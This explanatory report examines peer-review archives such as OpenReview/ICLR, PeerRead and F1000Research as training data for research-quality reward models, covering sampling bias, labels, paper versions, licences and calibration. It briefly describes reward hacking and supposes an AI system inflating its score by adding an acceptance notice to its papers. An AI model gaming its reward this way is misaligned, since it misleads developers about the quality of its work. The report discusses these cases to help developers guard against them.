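# Peer-review archives as training data for models that judge research quality

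## What a research-quality reward model is and why peer reviews are used to start one

A research-quality reward model is a machine-learning model that reads a research paper or proposal and gives it a score meant to reflect the quality of the research. Developers want one because AI systems can now propose ideas, run experiments and write up the results with little human help, and those systems need a signal that separates good work from bad. Peer review, in which scientists judge one another's papers before publication, has produced many public expert judgments of such documents, and several groups have used these as a starting point.

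The term "reward model" comes from reinforcement learning. A language model writes several answers to the same prompt, a scorer gives each answer a number, and the training procedure makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Over many thousands of rounds, the model shifts towards whatever the scorer rates highly. In mathematics or programming, the scorer can be a simple program that compares the answer with a key or runs some tests. Where no such check exists, developers train a second model, called the reward model, to imitate human judgements and use its output as the score. The human judgements it is first trained on, before any model-generated labels are added, are called its seed data.

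Reward models usually learn from comparisons. A person sees two answers and picks the better one. The standard assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the person prefers answer *i* to answer *j* with probability

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)/\beta}}$$

where $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the hidden qualities of the two answers and $\beta$ sets how erratic the choices are. Equal quality gives a coin toss. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely.

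Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to research because research has no answer key. The usual substitute is a benchmark, a fixed test with a numerical result, but *PaperScorer* (Konan, Liu and Liu, 2026) points out that many contributions have no benchmark and that researchers disagree about which of the existing ones matter. Running experiments to judge each proposal is impractical, because reinforcement learning needs thousands of verdicts and a single new training method may take days to test on expensive hardware. Even then the result is only a measurement, and someone still has to decide whether it was worth having. Peer reviewers judge research by reading a report of experiments that are already finished.

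### One submission, from upload to decision

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences, publishes more of its reviewing than most. ICLR's author guidelines for the current round require papers to be anonymous, have at most nine pages of main text, and be submitted by 16 September 2026. The reviewers are other researchers, many of whom must review because they have submitted papers. They may read the appendix and the code, but they don't have to.

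Each paper typically gets three to five reviews. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) describes the review form that ICLR used in 2024 and 2025. Reviewers wrote a summary, strengths, weaknesses and questions, then gave numerical scores for soundness, presentation, contribution and their own confidence, and an overall rating of 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10. In its 2026 reviewer guide, ICLR asks reviewers to assess whether the paper tackles a specific question, whether the literature motivates the approach, whether the evidence supports the claims, and whether the work adds knowledge of value to the community. The guide also says that failing to beat the best existing results is not enough by itself to justify rejection. The overall rating is therefore roughly a judgment of whether the conference should accept the paper, which is close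 to but not the same as a judgment of whether the research is good.

The reviews went public on 29 October. Authors then had until 11 November to reply and to upload a revised paper, which software compares with the original. Reviewers can change their scores after reading the reply. A typical paper in the 2025 round might start with ratings of 3, 5, 5 and 6, an average of 4.75. If the reply persuades one reviewer to raise a 5 to a 6, the most common change that Kargaran and colleagues found, the average becomes 5. In 2025 about 75 per cent of ratings stayed the same, 23 per cent rose and 1 per cent fell.

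From 12 November to 2 December, the reviewers discuss the paper privately with the area chair, a researcher who oversees it. The area chair then writes a meta-review that weighs the reviews and the authors' reply and explains the recommendation. Authors learn the decision on 9 December. The ratings inform the decision, but it isn't calculated from them by a formula.

All this happens on OpenReview, a website with a programming interface that lets anyone download public records in bulk. It has operated since 2013, according to *Welcome and Congratulations to OpenReview!*, a notice from Code for Science and Society, which took it on as a sponsored project. Each conference or journal decides how open its reviewing will be, as the platform explains in *Read more about OpenReview*. ICLR makes nearly everything public, including the reviews, author replies, meta-reviews and decisions for papers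 it rejected. Together with the versions of the paper, these make up what this report calls a review record.

Even at ICLR, when a reviewer changes a rating, the new number replaces the old one on the public page, although earlier versions of the PDF stay available. Kargaran and colleagues could study the changes only because they had saved the first scores when the reviews came out. Pairing the earliest PDF with the displayed rating may therefore match a draft to a judgement based on later evidence.

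### Why not just ask a language model?

A developer could instead use a prompted judge, which is a general language model given a paper and an instruction to rate it, with no further training on review data. This costs little and is available today.

A prompted model's raw verdicts are hard to interpret. In a survey of the field, *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report that prompted models tend to give overly positive and generic feedback. Konan and colleagues found the opposite bias when they asked models for accept-or-reject decisions on conference papers. On a test set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, GPT-5.5 rejected far more often than it accepted, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned the same way less strongly. Rewording the prompts did not reliably improve accuracy. Moving the cut-off between accept and reject generally did, but to find the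 right cut-off the researchers still needed human labels, in the form of a small sample of papers whose real outcomes they knew.

A skewed cut-off matters a great deal for filtering papers and much less for reinforcement learning. If training compares several attempts at the same task, a judge that marks everything two points too low does no harm, because the error cancels out. The order of the scores is what matters, and the prompted judges ranked fairly well. Konan and colleagues trained their own model on past decisions and reached 68 per cent accuracy on ICLR papers, where guessing would give 50, but this was only 2.7 percentage points better than the best general model. On a second collection they assembled from preprints and conference proceedings, their model led by 9 percentage points.

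The advantage of training on reviews is smaller than the enthusiasm for review data might suggest, although *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) concludes that training for the specific task improves AI reviewing more than using a larger prompted model does. A better reason to start with human data is that, without expert judgements from outside the model, nobody can tell whether a judge ranks research by what experts value or only by what language models favour, and reinforcement learning will optimise strongly for either. Wu and colleagues describe a system already trained with such a judge, CycleResearcher, which writes papers and learns from the scores of CycleReviewer, a companion model trained to mimic human reviewers' ratings.

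### How much human judgement is enough?

Developers need to work out how much human judgement a reward model requires before its score is worth optimising. A reward model is an imperfect proxy for the quality that people care about. As another model trains against it, the true quality of that model's output tends to rise at first and then stall or fall, while the proxy score keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking.

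Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far one can safely push for a given amount of data. Let *M* be the number of comparisons in the seed data. Let *K* be the optimisation budget, a limit on how far training may move the model's output from where it started, measured by KL divergence (a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions). The true quality of possible responses follows a bell curve with spread σ, and only a fraction *p* of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. Then no method whatever can improve average quality by more than

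$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The second term follows from the number of responses the data cover. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different responses, of which about 2*pM* are relevant to the given prompt, and the best of *n* draws from a normal distribution is roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the mean. The data provide no information about responses outside the comparisons. The budget *K* should therefore grow roughly as log(*pM*), and a larger budget risks optimizing for the proxy's errors.

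Returns diminish steeply because of the logarithm. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 40 per cent. Aouad and colleagues tested that range using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of the human judge. They trained much smaller reward models on its choices, then used the small models' scores to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses. In the main experiment, the square-root-of-log curve explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak quality. A plain logarithm fit almost as well, at 99.0 per cent, and a straight line explained 57.1 per cent.

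That is good news for anyone with a modest amount of seed data, but the theory predicts the shape of the curve without fixing the number of comparisons needed. Picking the best of 8,192 responses uses a budget of about 8, and with *p* set to 1, the paper's bounds put the comparisons needed to support that budget between about 1,500 and 4.5 million. For research, *p* is presumably well below 1, since a verdict on two image-generation papers is little help in judging a proof in learning theory. The judge in the experiment was also a model giving its own preferences on ordinary chat prompts. When the researchers added random noise that flipped a third of the labels, the curve kept its shape with a slightly looser fit. Random errors average out as data accumulate, but if a judge has a consistent wrong preference, collecting more of its comparisons will not correct it.

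Pooling comparisons from different sources does not guarantee a better reward model either. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), reward models trained on each of the popular open preference datasets, and on all of them combined, performed worse than one trained on the paper's own curated mixture.

### The case for the archives

Sun, Shen and van der Schaar (2025), in *OpenReview Should be Protected and Leveraged as a Community Asset for Research*, make the fullest argument for using review records this way. They argue that systems attempting open-ended work, such as writing a literature review or choosing a promising idea, lack good supervision at scale, and that crowd workers can't supply it. OpenReview has judgments of real submissions by people who work in the field, and it links each paper to its ratings, criticisms, replies and outcome in a regular structure. It holds over 36,000 ICLR submissions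 from 2017 to 2025 and grows every year, so a test built on it can be kept current.

Sun and colleagues see two kinds of training material in the archive: papers, which demonstrate how to do research, and reviews, which demonstrate how to judge it. The reviews could be used to train scoring models, and other systems could then improve against their scores. These scoring models are research-quality reward models. The archive is also free, though Sun and colleagues don't discuss this. ICLR's reviews and author replies carry a Creative Commons licence, CC BY 4.0, which permits reuse with credit.

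Sun and colleagues also worry about the field's growth, though they praise it. Submissions have grown faster than the number of experienced reviewers, and newcomers learn partly by copying the reviews they see. To show where this could lead, Sun and colleagues borrow a model from population genetics in which each year's reviews, good or bad, are copied from the previous year's. In the model, bad habits that take hold while the field is expanding are hard to remove later. The model is, as the researchers say, extremely simplified, and it doesn't measure how much imitation has affected reviews.

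Against this case stand four doubts: coverage, noise, bias and contamination.

A model trained on a peer-review archive can learn only from the papers and reviews in it. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems will publish the reviews of accepted papers, but those of rejected papers only if their authors opt in (NeurIPS, 2026, *Main Track Handbook*). Wu and colleagues note that most review datasets cover only machine learning and language processing. It is an open question whether a score learned from such data means anything in chemistry, or for a proposal that nobody has carried out yet.

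Researchers agree that peer review is noisy, but they disagree about how noisy it is and what the consequences are. When NeurIPS sent some papers to two separate committees, roughly half of the papers accepted by one were rejected by the other. Sun and colleagues argue that models should learn from disagreement between reviewers instead of treating one verdict as correct. That is reasonable for a model that writes critiques, but it helps less with a reward model, which has to return a single number.

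Bias is worse than noise because, as the scaling experiment shows, more data does not dilute it. Sun and colleagues warn that fields with more papers may dominate the training signal and skew what an evaluation model learns to rate highly. The meaning of a rating may also shift from year to year, and for 2026 ICLR changed the scale itself to 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10.

Peer-review data can be contaminated in two ways. Language models train on text that includes public reviews and decisions, so a model that appears to assess a paper may be recalling its outcome. Language models also now write some of the reviews. *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* (ICLR, 2026) describes running two detectors over every review and alerting area chairs to those that both flagged as entirely AI-generated. Area chairs were to treat the flag as one sign of a poor review, but a flag alone did not disqualify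 a review, so the 2026 records probably include some AI-generated ratings.

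## What the public archives contain and what they leave out

*A Dataset of Peer Reviews (PeerRead)* (Kang, Ammar and colleagues, 2018) introduced the first public collection, in five parts, of peer reviews meant for research. Until then, hardly anyone except journal editors and conference chairs had the access needed to study reviews in bulk.

| Part | Papers | Reviews | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
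| NIPS 2013–2017 | 2,420 | 9,152 | 2,420 | 0 |
| ICLR 2017 | 427 | 1,304 | 172 | 255 |
| ACL 2017 | 137 | 275 | 88 | 49 |
| CoNLL 2016 | 22 | 39 | 11 | 11 |
| arXiv 2007–2017 | 11,778 | none | 2,891 | 8,887 "probably rejected" |

NIPS is the old abbreviation for NeurIPS. ACL and CoNLL are conferences on language processing, and arXiv is a website where researchers post papers without peer review. (The text of the PeerRead paper gives 177 acceptances for ICLR, but only the 172 in its table fits a total of 427.)

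For ACL and CoNLL, Kang and colleagues arranged with the conference chairs and the operators of the submission system for people to donate papers and reviews. They kept a submission only if its author and at least one of its reviewers agreed, which produced 159 papers. The donated ACL reviews were longer than the ICLR ones (531 words against 346), and the researchers warn that volunteers' reviews are probably better than average.

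PeerRead collected its NIPS and ICLR reviews from the web, where they were already public. NIPS had posted anonymous reviews since 2013, but only for accepted papers, so the NIPS portion contains no rejected papers. That portion supplies 85 per cent of PeerRead's reviews. Of the roughly 3,000 papers in PeerRead with reviews, only 315 were rejected.

The ICLR reviews came without separate scores for qualities such as clarity and originality. Two of the researchers read each review and added the scores they guessed its writer would have given. In a trial on nine reviews that did have such scores, they could infer only about half of the scores, because the text didn't discuss the other qualities. Those they inferred were off by an average of 0.51 points on a five-point scale.

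### Papers presumed rejected

The arXiv part has outcomes but no reviews, and the outcomes are inferences. Kang and colleagues marked a paper as accepted if its title and authors matched an entry in a bibliography of published work, or if its title nearly matched that of a paper at one of nine leading venues. They marked a paper as "probably rejected" if it met all of these conditions:

- None of the nine venues had accepted it.
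- Its authors had filed it under language processing, machine learning or artificial intelligence.
- They had not also listed it outside computer science.
- They had posted it within a month of one of the venues' submission deadlines, before or after.
- The posting date coincided with that of at least one paper that one of the venues did accept.

A paper labelled this way is an implied reject, because the label is inferred from its absence from the proceedings without anyone having seen a rejection. The method is attractive because it works for any venue that publishes a list of accepted papers, even if its reviewing is confidential.

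To check their labels, the researchers looked for arXiv papers with an author comment saying they had been accepted at one of the venues. They found 364, of which their procedure had labelled 352 as accepted. Only one of the other 12 was a real mistake, caused by a changed title. This suggests that the procedure rarely labels an accepted paper as rejected. The check doesn't show whether the papers labelled as rejected were ever submitted to these venues, or whether they were accepted elsewhere.

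This second error appears to be common in PeerRead. In the test sets, about 31 per cent of the language-processing papers and 32 per cent of the machine-learning papers count as accepted, but under 8 per cent of the artificial-intelligence papers do. Many of the artificial-intelligence papers were probably never meant for the nine venues, though reviewers could conceivably have been much harsher in that field. A reward model trained on these labels would learn partly to recognise whether a paper was written for those venues, rather than whether it is good.

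### The current collections

Later collections are larger, and most come from OpenReview. Dycke, Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2022) assembled *NLPEER* from five sources and took the most care over permission. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built *Re²* to recover the exact papers that reviewers had read. For *Gen-Review*, Demetrio, Apruzzese and colleagues (2025) downloaded eight years of ICLR. *ReviewArena* has the widest range of papers and reviews of the four, covering seven conferences and journals.

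| Collection | Venues and years | Papers | Human reviews | Rejected papers? | Licence on the source reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLPeer, Dycke and colleagues | ACL, CoNLL, COLING, ACL Rolling Review, F1000Research; 2012–2022 | 5,672 | 11,515 | Some; none from ACL Rolling Review | CC BY or CC BY-NC-SA, by source |
| Re², Zhang and colleagues | 24 conferences and 21 workshops on OpenReview; 2017–2025 | 19,926 | 70,668 | Where the venue releases them | CC BY 4.0 under OpenReview's terms |
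| Gen-Review, Demetrio and colleagues | ICLR; 2018–2025 | 32,652 | 124,615 | Yes, and withdrawn ones | CC BY 4.0 |
| *ReviewArena* | NeurIPS, ICLR, ICML, CoRL, COLM, EMNLP, TMLR; 2020–2026 | 51,529 | 196,099 | Where the venue releases them | CC BY 4.0 under OpenReview's terms |

Adding these totals together would count many papers several times. *An Analysis of Tasks and Datasets in Peer Reviewing* (Staudinger, Kusa and colleagues, 2024) examined 53 review datasets and found that 37 came from OpenReview. Most teams had downloaded their own copy instead of reusing someone else's, and 35 of the datasets included ICLR. For ICLR 2017, some datasets have 427 submissions and others 490 or 491, while a team that removed duplicates and empty reviews ended up with 354. At least one dataset inadvertently included workshop papers, which reviewers often treat more leniently.

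Because the datasets overlap, a model trained on one and tested on another may be tested on ICLR papers it has already seen, and the test then measures memorization. Predefined splits help only within a single dataset, and many datasets have none.

The archives' total sizes are also a poor guide to their contents. About 87 per cent of the papers in NLPeer come from F1000Research, a publishing platform whose content is mostly medicine and natural science, and the other 723 are conference papers. Gen-Review has 935 submissions for 2018 and 11,672 for 2025. Its last two years make up 58 per cent of the collection, so a model trained on all of it will mostly learn the preferences of recent reviewers. Gen-Review also contains 81,850 reviews that Demetrio and colleagues generated with a language model for comparison. A developer who wants human seed data has to remove these.

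### Who decides what becomes public

Much of the research in this area is about ICLR because ICLR makes its rejected papers public. For instance, *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) examines how ICLR treats papers near the acceptance threshold and leaves out every venue that doesn't make its rejections public.

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that NeurIPS already had its opt-in rule for rejected papers when it moved its whole review process to OpenReview in 2021. Few authors opt in. In *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) tried to repeat an ICLR analysis on NeurIPS 2024, which had about 15,650 submissions. They found public reviews for roughly 4,562 accepted papers and 268 rejected ones, or 17 acceptances for every rejection. The rejected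 papers with public reviews were only a little over 2 per cent of those not accepted, and Xu and colleagues concluded that the sample was too skewed for drawing inferences about the conference.

Those 268 papers are also unlikely to be typical rejections. Authors have more reason to make a rejection public when they think the reviewers were wrong or when the paper was nearly accepted. Adding these papers to a training set gives a model some negative examples, but probably not representative ones.

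A collection can look balanced and still be missing many rejected papers. *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (2026) samples 113 accepted and 78 rejected position papers, which argue for a view about the field. The paper cautions against treating these counts as an acceptance rate, because rejected papers that were later withdrawn are not public on OpenReview.

An archive that contains only accepted papers can leave out the lower part of the rating scale. Suppose a conference receives nine papers, and reviewers rate each from 1 to 3 for soundness and from 1 to 3 for novelty. Every combination occurs once, and the overall rating is the sum of the two, so ratings run from 2 to 6. If the conference accepts and publishes only papers rated 5 or more, the archive contains three papers, rated 5, 5 and 6.

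A model that predicted 5.33, the archive's average rating, for every paper would have an average error of only 0.44 points on the archive. Over all nine papers, its average error would be 1.48, and it would overrate the worst paper, which reviewers rated 2, by 3.33 points. If the developer rescaled the archive's ratings to run from 0 to 1, the papers rated 5 would get a 0, even though only one of the nine papers was rated higher.

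The archive also shows a false trade-off between soundness and novelty. The two scores are uncorrelated across all nine papers, but among the three accepted papers, the one with a soundness of 2 has a novelty of 3, while the two with a soundness of 3 average 2.5 for novelty. The trade-off appears only because the papers that were weak on both were rejected.

The lack of weak papers matters a lot for a reward model. An AI system that is still learning to do research will probably produce mostly papers that no conference would accept, and it can improve only if the reward model can distinguish the bad ones from the very bad ones. An archive that contains only accepted papers has no examples of either.

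### Withdrawn papers

Even ICLR's archive is incomplete, because many authors withdraw their papers before the decision. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (2026) counts 19,814 submissions to ICLR 2026. The conference rejected 908 without review. Authors withdrew another 5,063 after they were rated but before a decision, and 13,726 received a decision. So 27 per cent of the rated papers have no accept or reject outcome.

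The 2025 round looks much the same. Gen-Review has 11,672 submissions for that year, including withdrawn ones. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) excludes withdrawn and incomplete cases and has 8,629, which is 26 per cent fewer.

A dataset's acceptance rate depends on how it treats withdrawn papers. Xu and colleagues keep a withdrawn paper if at least three reviewers had submitted confidence scores, and they report that ICLR accepted 28.5 per cent of papers in 2026. Dividing the same number of acceptances by the 13,726 papers with decisions gives about 39 per cent.

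Counting withdrawals as rejections may be misleading, even though authors tend to withdraw after bad reviews. In the NeurIPS experiment that sent papers to two committees, authors withdrew 118 of the 882 papers after seeing the first reviews. The withdrawal rate was 45 per cent higher among papers outside the experiment. Beygelzimer and colleagues suspect that authors in the experiment were less likely to withdraw because they had two chances of acceptance. If so, a withdrawal reflects the author's estimate of the odds as well as the quality of the paper, and similar papers can end up in different categories.

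*Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026), which uses ICLR records to compare ways of selecting research, excludes withdrawn papers from its main analysis because withdrawing after reviews differs from being rejected. That makes sense for a study of decisions, but excluding them from a reward model's training data would remove many of the weaker papers the model needs. ICLR leaves the ratings of withdrawn papers online, so a developer can keep these papers by training on ratings instead of decisions, which would require dropping them or guessing the outcome. These ratings are imperfect, though, because a paper withdrawn early may have missed some of the discussion that shaped other papers' final ratings.

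Nothing similar can rescue the 908 papers that ICLR turned away at the door. They have no reviews.

### Which version of the paper

An archive may hold three versions of the same paper: the original submission, a revision made during the discussion, and the camera-ready version, which is the final file for publication if the paper is accepted. The reviewers' first comments are about the original submission. Zhang and colleagues compared 15 earlier datasets and found that most came with no guarantee that this version was included.

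A camera-ready file reveals the decision because only accepted papers have one. It also names the authors, and ICLR's template adds a notice at the top that the paper was published at the conference. If a dataset combined camera-ready files of accepted papers with submitted drafts of rejected ones, a model could predict the decisions almost perfectly by looking for the notice. An AI system trained against that model could then raise its score by adding the notice to its own papers.

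Deleting the notice and the names only partly solves the problem. Accepted papers have usually gone through weeks of criticism and response, and the final text may include experiments that a reviewer asked for. A model would still learn to tell reviewed papers from unreviewed ones, and an AI system's first draft is unreviewed however good it is.

To get the right version of each paper, Zhang and colleagues looked up every venue's submission deadline for each year, then used the paper's revision history on OpenReview to find the last file uploaded before it. They began with 68 conferences going back to 2013 and finished with 45 conferences and workshops, none earlier than 2017. Re² has fewer papers than Gen-Review has from ICLR alone, and the strict rule about versions is probably one reason.

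Dycke and colleagues pair each draft with a revised version, which is useful for studying how papers change, as long as the developer gives the model the draft. Kang and colleagues used the first arXiv version of each paper. For papers presumed rejected, that version may have been posted up to a month before or after the submission deadline, so it may not be the version reviewers read.

For ratings, the early ones are hard to get because later ones replace them on the public page. *Who Pays for Open Review?* averages each paper's ratings as they stood after the discussion. Kargaran and colleagues saved the first ratings before they were replaced, but technical problems left them without these for just under 5 per cent of papers. Re² includes rating changes, and *ReviewArena* includes the revisions that NeurIPS reviewers made in 2025 after reading the authors' replies.

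The cleanest training pair is the submitted paper with its first ratings, because both predate any feedback to the authors. This pair is also the least common, so most developers will have to use the final ratings instead.

### Outside machine learning

F1000Research is the main public source of reviews in other sciences. It publishes an article soon after submission, and named reviewers then review it in public. They choose "Approved", "Approved with Reservations" or "Not Approved" instead of giving a numerical score. An article passes once it has two approvals, or one approval and two approvals with reservations. Authors can revise an article for another round of review, and every version stays online.

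*FMMD* (Zhuang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) collects everything on the platform up to 1 January 2026. Of its 10,914 articles, 8,939 have at least one review, for a total of 26,123 reviews. Most are in medicine and the natural sciences, with fewer in social science. FMMD keeps figures, tables and layout, and it links each review to the exact version of the article that the reviewer read. It matches reviews to versions better than most data from OpenReview does.

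The verdicts mean something different, however. ICLR reviewers compare papers that compete for a place, while F1000Research reviewers judge whether an article is sound enough to pass. In FMMD, 5,755 articles have passed, 1,227 still need revision and 1,957 are only partly reviewed. Excluding the partly reviewed articles, 82 per cent have passed. In their own F1000Research collection, Dycke and colleagues counted an article as passed only if every reviewer approved its first version, and got 34 per cent. Neither figure is comparable to an ICLR acceptance rate, because the platform never permanently rejects an article after review, and one that fails today may pass later. A three-way verdict also can't separate a competent study from an outstanding one, and a reward model must make that distinction once an AI system can reliably produce competent work.

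Even in a dataset with well-matched versions, the choice of examples can confound quality with revision. To test whether models could predict verdicts, Zhuang and colleagues used articles whose final version had three approvals as positive examples and first versions with three "Not Approved" verdicts as negative examples, with 639 in each group. Many of the positive examples had presumably been revised, while none of the negative ones had, so a model could do fairly well by spotting signs of revision. The selection also removes every article on which the three reviewers disagreed, which makes the task easier than real judging.

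*MMReview* (Gao, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) covers more subjects with far fewer papers. It tests AI reviewers on 240 papers in 17 fields, selected from 51,881 papers from ICLR, NeurIPS and the journal *Nature Communications*. Two language models sorted the papers by field, and people settled disagreements. Of the 240 papers, 115 are about artificial intelligence and 13 are about chemistry. Eight of the chemistry papers were rejected. *Nature Communications* releases review files only for articles it publishes, so the rejected papers presumably came from the machine-learning conferences. If so, the test provides little evidence of how chemists judge chemistry.

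Staudinger and colleagues found only five datasets that covered several disciplines, three from F1000Research and two from the journal PeerJ. One of the PeerJ datasets spans biology, chemistry, medicine, environmental science and computing, and includes both first submissions and later revisions, but Staudinger and colleagues list it as not publicly available. None of the collections described here was built to cover proposals for research not yet done.

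### Consent and licences

A review can be free to read online without being licensed for model training. Dycke and colleagues reported in 2022 that OpenReview attached no explicit licence to its public material, which made reuse legally doubtful. By 2024, Staudinger and colleagues reported that OpenReview's terms specified CC BY 4.0, which also permits commercial use. They also found that datasets built from OpenReview rarely passed the licence on and that many had no clear licence at all. A developer who downloads one of these datasets may have to check the original source to find out what is allowed.

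Consent is a separate matter from copyright. Staudinger and colleagues call many of these datasets ethically questionable because the reviewers may have had no chance to opt out. Demetrio and colleagues defend Gen-Review's data collection by pointing out that it complies with OpenReview's terms of use. Both can be right, since a reviewer can accept a website's terms without expecting the review to be used to train a model.

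NLPeer required an open licence at the source or explicit consent, a stricter standard that excluded most of PeerRead. Dycke and colleagues took only the donated ACL and CoNLL parts, 158 of PeerRead's 14,784 papers. They added new donations from the COLING 2020 conference and from ACL Rolling Review, a shared reviewing system for language-processing conferences. Reviewers for ACL Rolling Review could ask for credit by name. The team removed everyone else's personal details, and at least one member checked the conference reviews by hand.

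These new parts are under a CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 licence, which forbids commercial use and requires adapted versions to be shared on the same terms. A company building a commercial reward model would have to leave them out or negotiate a separate licence. Whether a trained model counts as an adaptation of its training data is legally unsettled, so the share-alike condition is a risk even for academic groups that plan to release their models. The F1000Research, ACL and CoNLL parts are under the more permissive CC BY licence.

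Asking for consent also changes what ends up in the data. Every paper in the ACL Rolling Review part was later accepted, as were 93 per cent of those from COLING. Ratings in the donated parts skew positive, which Dycke and colleagues attribute to who chose to take part. The donated parts also average only 1.43 reviews per paper for ACL Rolling Review and 1.27 for COLING, so there is often no second review to average with the first. ICLR and F1000Research avoid these gaps by making public reviews a condition of taking part.

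## Turning a review record into a training label

A reward model needs a target to learn from, and a review record contains several candidates: each reviewer's overall rating and sub-scores, and the verdict of an area chair who may have disagreed with the reviewers. Developers have to pick one of these or combine them, and the choice can change which of two papers the model learns to prefer.

Take two invented ICLR submissions, rated on the scale that the conference used in 2025.

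| | Paper A | Paper B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall ratings | 3, 6, 6, 8 | 5, 6, 6, 6 |
| Reviewers' confidence (1–5) | 4, 3, 3, 2 | 4, 3, 3, 3 |
| Soundness (1–4) | 2, 3, 3, 3 | 2, 3, 3, 2 |
| Decision | Reject | Accept |
| Mean rating | 5.75 | 5.75 |
| Confidence-weighted rating | 5.33 | 5.69 |
| Mean soundness | 2.75 | 2.5 |

The choice of label can change which paper a model learns to rate higher. If papers A and B have the same mean rating, but A has a higher soundness score and only B was accepted, a model trained on decisions learns to rate B higher, one trained on mean ratings learns to rate them equally, and one trained on soundness scores learns to rate A higher.

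### The decision

To train on decisions, let *z* be 1 if the conference accepted the paper and 0 if it rejected it. The model reads the paper and returns *p*, its estimate of the probability of acceptance. The usual training loss is cross-entropy:

$$L = -\left[z\log p + (1-z)\log(1-p)\right]$$

Only one of the two terms counts for each paper. For Paper A, *z* is 0, so the loss is −log(1 − *p*). If a model gave A a 40 per cent chance, the loss would be 0.51. At 90 per cent, it would be 2.30. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total loss over all papers, so confident mistakes have the most influence.

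Konan and colleagues used a language model that answers with a single word, "Accept" or "Reject". They divided the probability the model assigned to "Accept" by the sum of the probabilities it assigned to both words. This gives the continuous score that a reward model has to provide, even though every training label was a yes or a no.

The decision is attractive as a label mainly because it includes the area chair's judgement. NeurIPS's *2025 Area Chair (AC) Guidelines* (2025) tell area chairs to read the comments carefully and not to focus too much on the scores. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) describes accepting papers that area chairs had argued for despite the reviewers' objections, and rejecting some highly rated papers because an area chair had found a serious problem that the reviewers missed. At ICLR in 2024, the lowest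 mean rating of an accepted paper was 3.60 and the highest of a rejected paper was 8.00, according to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Statistics*.

The decision also reflects disagreement among the reviewers, which an average doesn't show. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* groups ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025 by mean rating. ICLR accepted 32.7 per cent of papers with a mean between 5 and 6, and the accepted papers typically had less spread in their ratings than the rejected ones. Below 5 the pattern reversed, presumably because a weak paper needs at least one enthusiastic reviewer to have any chance. Papers A and B have the same mean, but B is more likely to be accepted.

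However, a decision holds at most one bit of information. Paper A gets the same label as a paper that all four reviewers rated 1. A small change in ratings can also flip the label near the cut-off, where many papers sit. In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) modelled ICLR 2026 as if the conference had accepted papers by highest mean rating alone. In that model, about 30 per cent of decisions would flip if one randomly chosen reviewer moved a rating by one level.

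Some decisions have nothing to do with the paper. In 2025, NeurIPS reversed its decisions on 11 papers because a co-author had been grossly negligent as a reviewer. These are too few to matter among 21,575 submissions, but the conference's selectivity affects every label. NeurIPS accepted 24.52 per cent of submissions, and the chairs say that space played a negligible role because they accepted fewer papers than the venue could hold. Yet the acceptance rate was in line with previous years even though submissions had more than doubled since 2020, which suggests that the standard depends at least partly on the competition. A rejection may therefore mean that a paper was worse than the top quarter that year rather than below a fixed standard.

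### Why models learn to reject

Conferences reject most papers, and a model trained on the natural mix tends to reject nearly everything it is unsure about. The reason is easiest to see by splitting the log-odds of acceptance into two parts:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} + \log\frac{P(x \mid \text{accept})}{P(x \mid \text{reject})}$$

Here π is the share of papers that the conference accepts, and *x* is the paper's content. The last term measures how much more typical that content is of accepted papers than of rejected ones. With an acceptance rate of 30 per cent, the first term is −0.85, so the content has to be 2.3 times as typical of accepted papers as of rejected ones before *p* passes one half. Few papers give such a clear signal, so the model labels most of them "Reject". Even if the model's probabilities are accurate, turning them into verdicts with a cut-off at one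 half causes this problem.

Konan and colleagues measured a model's bias toward accepting or rejecting papers as the share of accepted papers it judged correctly minus the share of rejected papers it judged correctly. For a model reading the text of ICLR papers, the gap was −34.5 percentage points after training on accepted and rejected papers in their natural proportions. Adjusting the cut-off using a validation set overcorrected the gap to +27.9, while training on equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers brought it to −6.6. For a model reading images of the pages, balanced training moved the gap from −9.2 to +1.8.

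Konan and colleagues dropped many rejected papers to get equal numbers of accepted and rejected ones, which reduced about 40,000 ICLR submissions to 25,000. This is a serious drawback for a reward model, which needs examples of weak work. A developer could instead keep every paper and multiply the loss on accepted ones by 2.3, which gives the same balance at a 30 per cent acceptance rate.

A model trained on balanced data then gives probabilities for an imaginary conference that accepts half its submissions. To convert them to a real acceptance rate π, Konan and colleagues add the missing term back:

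$$p_{\text{cal}} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell}{\tau} + \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\right)$$

In this formula, ℓ is the model's log-odds and σ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability. A temperature τ above 1 corrects overconfidence by pulling every prediction towards uncertainty. The researchers choose τ using validation papers at the natural acceptance rate. If the balanced model gives Paper A a 60 per cent chance of acceptance and τ is 1, that chance becomes 39 per cent at a real acceptance rate of 30 per cent. On ICLR papers, adding the term cut the average gap between stated probability and actual frequency from 0.13 to between 0.02 and 0.03.

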